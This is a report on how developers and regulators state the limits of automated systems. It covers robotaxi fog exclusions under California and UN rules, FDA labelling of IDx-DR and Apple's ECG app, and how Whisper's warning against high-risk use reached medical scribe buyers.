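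A shared vocabulary also helps with limits that depend on each other. The trial guidance that HORIBA MIRA cites describes a vehicle allowed to travel at 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain. The fog service's car needs about 18 metres to stop at 25 mph, so the developer might similarly allow visibility down to 40 metres at that speed instead of excluding all fog with visibility below 100 metres.

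ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems. It replaced a 2020 document that HORIBA MIRA cites to support testing chosen scenarios instead of simply accumulating miles. Testing chosen scenarios suits rare conditions such as dense fog, which a test fleet might meet only a few times a year.

### What California asks

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules of April 2026, requires permit applicants to submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case and to describe their evidence on failures of parts, dangers that arise when every part works as built, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The department can consult outside experts and ask for more information, but it judges a description of the safety case and may never see all the evidence behind it. HORIBA MIRA recommends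 a similar arrangement for Britain, because a full safety case may be too large for a regulator to examine.

Under section 228.08, the applicant must also certify that it has designed its vehicles so that they can't drive themselves outside the ODD, list restricted conditions and describe how the vehicles react to them. Paragraph (a)(4) includes fog among these conditions and requires the applicant to explain how a vehicle identifies weather bad enough that it has to stop. The fog developer would therefore have to disclose the exclusion, explain how the car recognises fog and describe what it does next. This covers most of the four steps, but the paragraph doesn't require a measurable limit, so an applicant could apparently write "dense fog" and leave the department to ask what that means.

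Read literally, the certificate also conflicts with the rules on how a vehicle may react. A car that cannot drive itself in dense fog would have to stop at the edge of a fog bank, but the rules allow it to keep going until it reaches a safe place to stop. The sensible reading is that the car must not start or continue a normal trip outside its ODD but may drive far enough to end the trip safely. The certificate would be easier to check if it stated how far and how fast the car may go while doing so.

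The rules make it harder to remove an exclusion than to add one. To remove a restricted condition from its permit, a company must apply again with an updated safety case and wait for approval. Most companies must also complete at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD. Adding a weather restriction is not on the list of changes that need advance approval. This difference is sensible because a company that discovers a danger in fog should be able to stop driving in it the same day.

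When the department imposes a limit itself, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways, the company must submit data showing how it has addressed the problem before the department will lift the limit.

### What the UN rules ask

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as EU members do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June and describes a framework built around the safety case.

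Neither changed national law on that day. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Each country that has signed up to the global regulation decides whether to write it into national law (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

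#### Describing the ODD

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of the global regulation, lists what a manufacturer must include in its operational design domain (ODD): geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. The safety case must then show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

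The draft contains no numerical performance requirements. A Japanese official who helped lead the work said the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach lets each developer choose a fog limit that suits its sensors. But two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same limit, especially because the drafting group has postponed a standard vocabulary for ODDs to a later phase.

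UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Authorities can judge the fog service's fallback against this standard. A competent driver who met dense fog would slow down and perhaps pull off the road, so a car that continued at 45 mph would fall short of the standard whatever its ODD.

#### Behaviour at the limit

The UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches when it can't continue. For a car stopped on a foggy road, this is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because the car could still be hit.

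Officials are also writing guidance on how to apply the rules. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that authorities could check a manufacturer's claims with tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, according to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summaries of the drafting papers. Tests outside the ODD are particularly useful for exclusions, because testing the fog service's car only in clear air would not show whether it detects fog.

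Another proposal, from SAE International, could weaken the monitoring of exclusions. It would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if the risk arose "within the declared ODD". A company might argue that a car's failure to stop before entering dense fog didn't count, because the fog was outside its ODD. But the car has to recognise the edge of the fog while it is still inside the ODD, so missing the edge is better interpreted as a failure within the ODD.

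Other open questions, raised in a British paper from September listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), are when a feature should switch off after a vehicle leaves its ODD and what the vehicle should record afterwards. Without those records, investigators might not be able to tell whether a car failed to detect fog or detected it and stopped badly. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

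#### Information for users

The January draft requires a system to tell users immediately whether their attempt to switch on a feature has succeeded. For example, a driver who tried to use automated driving in dense fog would learn at once that it had not started. This feedback prevents a dangerous misunderstanding, but it comes when the driver is already in the fog. Someone deciding whether to buy the car, or to take it over a foggy mountain pass, needs to know about the limit earlier.

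Sidley thinks the United States is unlikely to copy the global regulation into federal law, though the regulation may still influence American regulators. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases. It plans to accept comments until at least July 2027.

### What operators publish

Operators' public descriptions usually state which driving conditions the company excludes or allows, but include little of the supporting evidence. The entries for three companies show how differently they treat fog.

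| Company and document | Fog | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 ODD statement | Allows any fog, but the company may restrict service in certain weather | How thick the fog must be before Waymo restricts service |
| Nuro, California's 2025 list | Allows light to moderate fog | Where moderate fog ends |
| Mercedes-Benz, California's 2025 list | Excludes heavy fog | Where heavy fog begins |

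Waymo's wording is the broadest, which fits its aim of driving in almost all everyday conditions, but it makes temporary restrictions harder to predict. A passenger with a hospital appointment can't tell from it whether the service will run on a foggy morning. Nuro and Mercedes-Benz both set limits, but "moderate" and "heavy" don't specify a distance that an outsider could check.

An older Waymo description, from 2020, which HORIBA MIRA quotes at length, gives more detail on how the company enforces its limits. Passengers could not choose a destination outside the approved area, and the software would not plan a route beyond it. Waymo had also designed its cars to detect sudden changes, such as a snowstorm, and come to a safe stop until conditions improved. The description covers three of the four steps in the fog example, but not how Waymo measures the limit. It also describes only what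 the cars should do, so a regulator would still need to know how often they detected a storm in time and where they stopped.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five claims, including that the vehicles are safe in normal operation and when something fails. The framework shows where an argument about fog would belong, but to judge that argument a reader would need Aurora's fog limit, its test results and the number of times its trucks had encountered fog on the road.

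## How medical device labelling states who and what is excluded

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the labelling of most medical AI devices, including the instructions for use, before they go on sale. Unlike a reader of Aurora's safety case framework, a clinic can usually find a device's limits in its labelling and some of the evidence behind them in a public FDA summary.

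### The parts of a label

An exclusion can appear in four parts of the labelling or in FDA's summary. The examples in the table come from IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

| Place | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indications for use | The condition and the patients the device is for | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Patients who have had retinal surgery |
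| Warnings | Serious hazards and how to avoid them | The device does not screen for glaucoma |
| Precautions | Special care that users should take | Some patients may need drops to widen their pupils |
| FDA's public summary | The evidence and the reasons for FDA's decision | No clinical data supported use in children |

The categories overlap in practice, and IDx-DR's maker actually lists the eye drops among its warnings.

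A contraindication means that clinicians should not use the device in that situation. Under FDA's labelling guidance, makers should list contraindications only for known hazards, not theoretical ones. Leaving a group of patients out of the indications means less, because the maker may have found that the device works badly for them, or may never have tested it on them because a larger trial would have cost too much.

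### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that screens for it in primary care clinics. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

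The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* limits the device to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and to photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400.

#### Patients it excludes

Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the contraindications. They cover patients who:

- are pregnant
- report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct
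- have had retinal surgery, laser treatment of the retina or injections into the eye
- have a diagnosis of macular edema, severe retinopathy or certain other retinal diseases
- should not have their retinas photographed, for example because a medicine has made them sensitive to light

A patient diagnosed with mild retinopathy is outside the indications but is not on this list. A doctor might reasonably screen that patient anyway, but should send someone with severe retinopathy straight to a specialist.

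The maker calls the list "exclusion criteria", and most of it matches the list of people excluded from the device's main trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The maker has therefore ruled out use in groups that the trial didn't study. This is sensible for most of these patients, since someone with floaters needs an eye examination whatever the software's result. But readers can't tell which entries are there because of evidence of harm. Pregnancy is on the label but not on the trial's list, and the maker gives no reason for adding it. It may be there because retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy, so pregnant patients may need closer monitoring than routine screening provides.

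#### Diseases it does not detect

The label warns that the device detects only diabetic retinopathy and that people with diabetes should see an eye care provider about glaucoma. The FDA requires a similar warning for every device of this type.

Abràmoff and colleagues explain that they did not test the device on other eye diseases because widespread evidence showed that early detection was effective and cost-effective for diabetic retinopathy, but such evidence was lacking for glaucoma, macular degeneration and many other conditions. Few model cards give a reason for deliberate exclusions, as this paper does.

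The trial gives a rough idea of how often the device misses signs of the excluded conditions. Among the 819 patients in the main analysis, 11 had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six. The researchers estimated that about two of those six had some form of glaucoma. Another 26 patients had retinal changes that can indicate macular degeneration, and the device did not flag 13. The researchers caution that the numbers are too small for firm estimates. Still, a patient who hears that the screening found nothing may skip the next eye examination unless the clinician passes on the warning.

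#### Images it cannot grade

IDx-DR checks the quality of the photographs before it looks for disease. In the trial, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. If the photographs were still too poor, the device reported "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis. The label tells clinics to retest or refer patients who get no result, because they may have serious retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract.

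The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. Specialists also graded a separate, more detailed set of images for 852 of them, and the researchers compared the two results.

| Specialists' finding | IDx-DR detected disease | IDx-DR did not detect disease | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 10 | 208 |
| No retinopathy or a mild form | 65 | 556 | 23 | 644 |

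IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients, or 96.1%. (FDA's summary gives the number without a result as 33 in one place and 38 in another, but only 33 fits the totals.) Among patients with a result, it detected the disease in 87.4% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 89.5% of those who didn't. The researchers had deliberately recruited some patients at higher risk, and adjusting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%.

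Ten of the 33 patients without a result had the disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home, it would find 173 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 83%. If it followed the instruction to refer them all, it would find 183, or 88%.

Patients with cataracts are within IDx-DR's indications but are less likely to benefit from it. About 29% of patients whose lenses were cloudy, or too hard to assess, were missing from the main analysis, compared with 5% of the others. IDx-DR was only part of the cause, because the specialists could not complete their own grading for 40 of the 73 missing patients.

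IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. To protect the results, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it until the end.

Competing devices have different limits. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*, EyeArt works with two Canon cameras and excludes only people already diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy. Its indications therefore include patients with known mild retinopathy, whom IDx-DR excludes. The FDA cleared another competitor, AEYE-DS, with the same patient limits as IDx-DR but for two cameras. These differences probably have more to do with what each company chose to test than with any difference in the disease.

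### A smartwatch ECG app

Apple's electrocardiogram (ECG) app uses a watch to record the heart's electrical signals for 30 seconds and checks the recording for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The FDA authorised the app in 2018 for use without a prescription, so users have to understand its limits without a clinician's help.

The app can check only certain heart rates, which Apple lists for both versions.

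| Beats per minute | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Cannot check reliably | Cannot check reliably |
| 50 to 99 | Reports a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation | Reports a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation |
| 100 to 120 | Reports atrial fibrillation; otherwise "inconclusive" | Reports atrial fibrillation or a high heart rate |
| 121 to 150 | Cannot check reliably | Reports atrial fibrillation or a high heart rate |
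| Above 150 | Cannot check reliably | Cannot check reliably |

Apple removed part of this exclusion in version 2, which the FDA cleared in October 2020. But an endurance athlete with a resting heart rate of 45 beats per minute is still outside the range, however good the recording. Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use* also excludes people with pacemakers and anyone under 22. The watch can measure heart rate in each recording, but it has to rely on the user to give their age.

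According to FDA's summary, the 2018 version of Apple's app was not for people with an earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Yet Apple had tested it on 301 people who were in atrial fibrillation at the time, about 93% of whom had a history of its permanent or persistent form, so a lack of accuracy data doesn't explain the exclusion. A more likely reason is that these users might change their treatment because of a reading, a risk FDA listed. Apple's 2022 instructions for some countries outside the EU allow people with known atrial fibrillation to use the app.

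When the app gave a diagnosis in the trial, it correctly identified 98.3% of people with atrial fibrillation. It gave no diagnosis for about one recording in eight. If those recordings count as misses, it identified 85.2% of people with the condition. Apple's support page gives the 98.3% figure and says it applies to classifiable results. The page also warns that inconclusive results may be more common in everyday use.

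### How much of the evidence is public

Few AI devices have public evidence as detailed as IDx-DR's. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that George Siontis of the University of Bern and colleagues analyzed public documents for 903 devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505 devices (55.9%) at the time of clearance. For almost a quarter, the company had reported that it did no such study, and for almost 20%, the documents did not specify whether there had been one.

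A device with no clinical study still has indications, and its maker claims to support every patient those indications cover, so missing evidence does not count as a stated exclusion. The IDx-DR label, by contrast, excludes most of the people who were left out of the device's trial.

FDA cleared 877 of the 903 devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers can often show this without a new clinical study. According to Innolitics, FDA cleared a 2021 version of IDx-DR without new clinical data, and the submission referred to the original trial. A company that reports no study for one submission may therefore still have relevant evidence from an earlier one.

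Other researchers scored FDA's public summaries for 1,012 AI devices on 17 categories of information about how the developer built the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after FDA published its 2021 principles for good machine-learning practice. A summary with a low score could still state its exclusions clearly, but readers would have little evidence for judging where the limits should be.

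*A trustworthy AI reality-check* found a similar pattern among 14 medical AI products, which scored between 6.4% and 60.9% for transparency. All 14 specified their inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where their training data came from. A hospital could therefore learn what kind of scan a product accepts, but often couldn't tell whether the developer had trained it on patients like the hospital's own.

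Prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow a set plan, are rarer still. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### Excluding children

The ECG app's minimum age of 22 comes from federal law, which counts anyone aged 21 or younger as a pediatric patient for medical devices. Digital Diagnostics also defines "adults" as people aged 22 or older. But the indications in FDA's IDx-DR summary give no age, so a clinic reading only those could reasonably believe they covered a 19-year-old with diabetes.

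According to FDA's summaries, no clinical data supported the use of either device in children. Apple stated the exclusion explicitly, whereas IDx-DR's indications imply it with the word "adults". If a label mentioned no age, a pediatrician couldn't tell whether the maker had tested the device on children, decided not to support them, or never considered them.

Public documents often don't show whether an AI device was tested on children. A review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 81.6% did not report the age of the people in their studies. Hayes reports that in an analysis of 903 devices, 117 of the 505 clinical studies provided information on age groups, which is 23.2% of the studies and 13% of the devices. Even a study that reports age groups may not have included children. The IDx-DR trial compared patients under 65 with older ones, but its youngest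 participant was 22.

### Off-label use

Using a device outside its authorised indications is called off-label use. US federal law generally lets clinicians use a legally marketed device for any condition they judge appropriate. Suppose a 17-year-old with diabetes must wait six months to see an eye specialist. A doctor could use IDx-DR in the meantime, knowing that its accuracy at that age is uncertain. A positive result might get the patient an earlier appointment, but a negative result would not justify cancelling the original one.

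The manufacturer has less freedom. If Digital Diagnostics advertised IDx-DR to children's clinics, FDA could treat this as a new intended use that it had not authorised. The company may answer doctors' questions and, under FDA guidance finalised in January 2025, share sound scientific information about unapproved uses. FDA doesn't conclude that a company intends a use merely because the company knows that clinicians have adopted it. A manufacturer can therefore know that many clinics screen teenagers and still leave teenagers out of the indications.

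When FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route and the proposed labelling doesn't mention an off-label use that is reasonably likely and could cause harm, it can require the manufacturer to add a statement identifying that use as a limitation.

A maker could also enforce an age limit in software, for example by blocking image analysis when the birth date the clinic enters shows that the patient is too young. That would prevent accidental off-label use, but it would also stop the doctor in the example from making a considered exception. An override that asked the doctor to confirm the patient's age would work better. The argument for a firm block is stronger with a consumer app, because no clinician is there to weigh the risk.

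### FDA's rules for AI devices

FDA regulates AI devices under the same law as other medical devices, and has authorised about 1,450 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Makers usually need a new review before a significant change, but since 2022 the law has let them agree a plan for some changes with FDA in advance. Under such a plan, a maker might add a second camera once the device had passed the agreed tests with it, which would remove an exclusion without another application.

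In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that covers the whole life of an AI device, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. The draft recommends that labelling explain known limitations, such as a form of the disease that was rare in the training data. It also suggests that makers include an optional model card in the labelling, and gives an example that covers the device's intended use, performance and limitations. Even final FDA guidance does not bind companies. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview describes final guidance on planned changes and cybersecurity, but mentions no final version of this document.

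A model card could make medical exclusions easier to find by putting them next to the test results. But it would add little if it only repeated the indications without giving the reason for each exclusion.

### Instructions for use in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to supply safety and performance information relevant to the user, as *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* explains. The instructions for use must state the device's intended purpose, including its indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users. Makers must present any residual risk they have to tell users about as a limitation, contraindication, precaution or warning. The regulation also forbids makers from suggesting uses outside the intended purpose.

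The EU text of Apple's instructions repeats the indications and adds a paragraph on the target population. This paragraph specifies people aged 22 or over and states that users need no particular medical condition. Someone reading only the general indications would have to infer this.

However, the EU makes less of the evidence public. It requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most AI software. FDA publishes summaries for all the devices it clears or approves, although *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that they may lack information some readers need. The paper also cites a finding that only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. A European hospital may therefore get a clearer statement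 of whom a product is for but have more trouble checking that statement.

### Devices that accept any question

IDx-DR accepts photographs of the retina and has three possible outputs, so its maker can describe its limits on a single page. A medical chatbot's limits are harder to describe because patients can type anything and, as HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out, it may answer similar questions differently. By June 2026 FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI. In March, though, it had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which offers a maker closer contact with FDA and faster review.

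On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) includes the boundaries of intended use among the questions the technology raises. The FDA paper has no regulatory force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

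FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, because the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to test, MedTech Dive reports. But testing a sample can miss a topic that the device handles badly. Suppose a chatbot's indications cover 40 topics. Showing a failure rate below 1% on one topic takes about 300 answers without a dangerous one, so covering all 40 takes about 12,000. If the maker instead spread 300 questions evenly across the topics, each would get only seven or eight.

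Narrower indications reduce this work. A maker could offer a chatbot only to explain retinopathy screening results to adults with diabetes, and add a filter to block questions on other subjects. If the chatbot received 10,000 questions a day, 1,000 of them outside its indications, a filter that caught 95% of those would let 50 through. If the filter also mistakenly blocked 2% of the permitted questions, 180 of them would go unanswered each day.

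A filter can't detect facts that the patient leaves out, such as a pregnancy when the patient asks only when to return for screening. The chatbot could ask about pregnancy and symptoms before answering, as clinic staff should before using IDx-DR, though each extra question would make some people give up.

Refusing to answer an excluded question can also be dangerous. If a patient writes that one eye has suddenly gone dark, the chatbot should urge them to seek emergency care, even if its indications cover only screening results. The maker therefore has to test how the chatbot responds to questions outside its indications, much as a robotaxi developer has to test how a car responds to fog it isn't meant to drive in.

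A maker could also limit the answers themselves, for example by having the software choose from passages that clinicians have approved. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, summarising earlier FDA advice, says makers should consider, among other things, whether generative AI is appropriate for the intended use. For explaining one of three screening results, fixed passages would probably be safer and much easier to test. They would be less useful to a patient with an unusual question, who might ask a general-purpose chatbot instead.

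Some makers avoid these requirements by excluding medical uses. American law does not treat software as a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature did not require a submission to FDA before launch, according to MedTech Dive. Limiting the intended use to wellness can keep a product out of FDA's premarket review, but customers may still have medical questions about their glucose readings.

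## Whether deployers and users learn of exclusions

Dexcom can directly tell the people who use its glucose sensors about the wellness limit, but many exclusions have to pass through several organisations before they reach a user. For example, a developer releases a model, another company builds it into a product, a hospital buys the product, and a doctor uses it with a patient.

For an exclusion to protect that patient:

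- the developer has to publish it
- the product maker and the hospital have to find it
- they have to understand that it covers what they plan to do
- they have to pass it on to the doctor
- the doctor has to act on it

If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, all of them would succeed only about a third of the time. A product maker can reduce the number of steps by blocking the excluded use in software, because then the doctor doesn't need to know about the exclusion.

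Most of the available evidence concerns whether people have access to documentation, or what they say they read. Very little shows whether a warning changed what anyone did. A hospital can have access to a model card that nobody there opens, and a doctor can read a warning and carry on as before.

### Whisper

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, is free for anyone to download and build into a product. OpenAI's *Model Card* recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where mistakes could have serious consequences, and strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before they deploy it. The exclusion is deliberate, since OpenAI expected such uses and based its advice on the model's accuracy.

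Nabla makes an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023), a post by Nabla, explains why the company built on Whisper. Nabla tested several speech recognition systems on everyday sentences and on short sentences containing medical terms. Whisper got 26.7% of the English medical terms wrong, compared with 21.9% for Microsoft's system, but was slightly better at everyday English. Nabla then trained Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of additional recordings, which reduced the errors on medical terms to 19.6%. The post doesn't mention OpenAI's advice or that Whisper might invent text.

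#### How often Whisper invented text

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from research interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got this slightly wrong and then added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl.

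Whisper invented text in 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false link to a website. They probably missed some cases, because they looked only for text that changed between two runs of the same recording.

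The recordings averaged ten seconds, so a 15-minute consultation is about as long as 90 of them. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, about 72% of consultations would contain some. Real consultations differ from research interviews, and OpenAI has since updated the model, but an error rate that looks negligible for a sentence can be serious for a whole document. This helps explain why a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

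Whisper's design makes this kind of error likely. Part of the model works like a language model, producing whatever text best fits the sound, and it may produce a fluent sentence even when the sound contains no speech. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and their recordings were 41% non-vocal on average, compared with 15% for the others. Nabla's test sentences probably contained few long pauses, so they were a poor way to find this problem.

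#### Who had read the warning

In October 2024, the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's transcription tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

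Nabla told the reporters that it knew Whisper could invent text. *How Nabla uses Whisper*, a reply by Raison and Humeau, gives Whisper's "well-documented limitations" as the reason the company had spent three years and $5 million on its own version. The reply doesn't mention OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses. Nabla may have believed that the advice did not apply, because it had retrained the model and because a doctor makes the decisions and is supposed to check each note. OpenAI's phrase "decision-making contexts" can be read that way.

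There is less evidence about what health systems, clinicians and patients learn. The investigation does not report whether any of the 40 health systems had read OpenAI's card before buying. Nabla's product reminded clinicians to review and edit their notes, but that reminder doesn't tell them that the software might add a sentence nobody said. Patients may learn even less. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, described a consent form from her child's doctor that asked permission to share the recording with outside companies. She objected on privacy grounds, and nothing in her account suggests that the form discussed accuracy.

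The warning also became weaker as other companies repeated it. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, advises using Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains". ChatGPT wrote that summary, and Microsoft also tells readers to consult the original card. IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error-prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024) attributes the same weaker wording to OpenAI. A hospital that reads "with caution" might reasonably go ahead and ask doctors to check the notes, whereas one that reads "against use" should at least ask the vendor for evidence. NVIDIA describes its version of Whisper as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's card, so its customers will see the warning only if they follow the link.

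OpenAI also set different limits for different Whisper users. It told Healthcare IT News that it prohibits certain high-stakes uses on its own service but only recommends against them in the model card for the downloadable version (Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). OpenAI can close the account of a customer that breaks its rules, but it has no practical way to monitor or stop people who have downloaded the model.

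#### Nabla's defence

As one reason to trust its product, Nabla said that its software splits each draft note into separate facts and checks each against the transcript. This can catch errors the software makes when it writes the note, but it may miss errors already in the transcript. Nabla also reported that nearly 10,000 physicians had given feedback and that invented text had never emerged as a significant issue, though physicians can report only the invented text they notice.

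The company then ran the 187 problem recordings through its own model, and Nabla (2024) reported that human reviewers found no invented text. This is good evidence that the model doesn't share Whisper's failures on those recordings, but much weaker evidence about how it performs in consultations. The researchers had chosen these recordings because an early version of Whisper failed on them, and by December 2023 OpenAI's updated version failed on only 12. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies failed on none. Nabla's test also checked only for invented text, so a model that left out half of what people said could have passed.

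Doctors cannot easily check, because Nabla deletes the recording by default. The company argues that keeping recordings would create more privacy and ethical problems than it would solve, and it lets clinicians save one if the patient and employer agree. The privacy concern is reasonable, but without the recording, a doctor who is unsure about a sentence can rely only on memory.

#### What has happened since

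Whisper remains popular. Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that one version, large-v3, is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. In the month before the Associated Press investigation, one version was downloaded about 4.2 million times.

Zolkepli also tested large-v3 on audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 recordings of quiet background noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These rates are far above Koenecke's 1.4% because nearly all the recordings in that study contained speech. A hospital should test a scribe on silence to find out what it writes during a physical examination, when nobody may speak for a minute.

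Product makers can also lose safeguards without meaning to. Whisper's original software has settings that help it skip probable silence and reject suspicious text. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, does not offer those settings. A company could plan to rely on them after reading OpenAI's documentation, then find that its own system lacks them.

Retraining Whisper can make it invent fewer words but may also make it worse at transcribing real speech. A Malaysian version, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the quiet recordings. But it correctly transcribed only 41% of a set of phrases that people might say, compared with 70% for large-v3. In a consultation, leaving out an allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. Zolkepli avoided this loss of accuracy by also training Whisper on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends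 to invent. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 quiet recordings and transcribed 83% of the phrases.

Speech recognition systems still work less well for some speakers than for others. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that six popular systems all performed worse for people with aphasia. A clinic that treats stroke patients would need to know this before buying one.

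### Hospitals and other buyers

A buyer can learn about a product's problems and still approve it, as Ontario did with AI scribes. The province invited bids from scribe makers and approved 20 of them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators had noticed inaccurate notes from most of these vendors during the bidding process. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, reports that all 20 had at least one problem in testing. More than half produced incorrect medical information, such as the wrong medicine, and 45% invented content.

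The scoring system helps explain why the errors the evaluators found didn't stop the approvals. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total score, and a presence in Ontario for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A local vendor with no marks for accuracy could therefore finish 26 points ahead of a perfectly accurate one from elsewhere if they scored the same on everything else.

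The process also relied heavily on what vendors wrote about themselves and didn't require live demonstrations. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or security certificate. An exclusion that a vendor left out of its bid could easily have gone unnoticed.

By testing a model on its own data, a hospital can discover limits that the vendor never mentioned. Many American hospitals do such testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their patient records system. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% had checked for bias. These checks don't show that anyone had read the vendor's documentation, and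 the survey covered predictive models in general, so it can't show how hospitals handle AI scribes.

Even a careful buyer may struggle to compare products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, most with actors or written for the study. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. One product received written transcripts instead of audio, so not all of the errors came from speech recognition.

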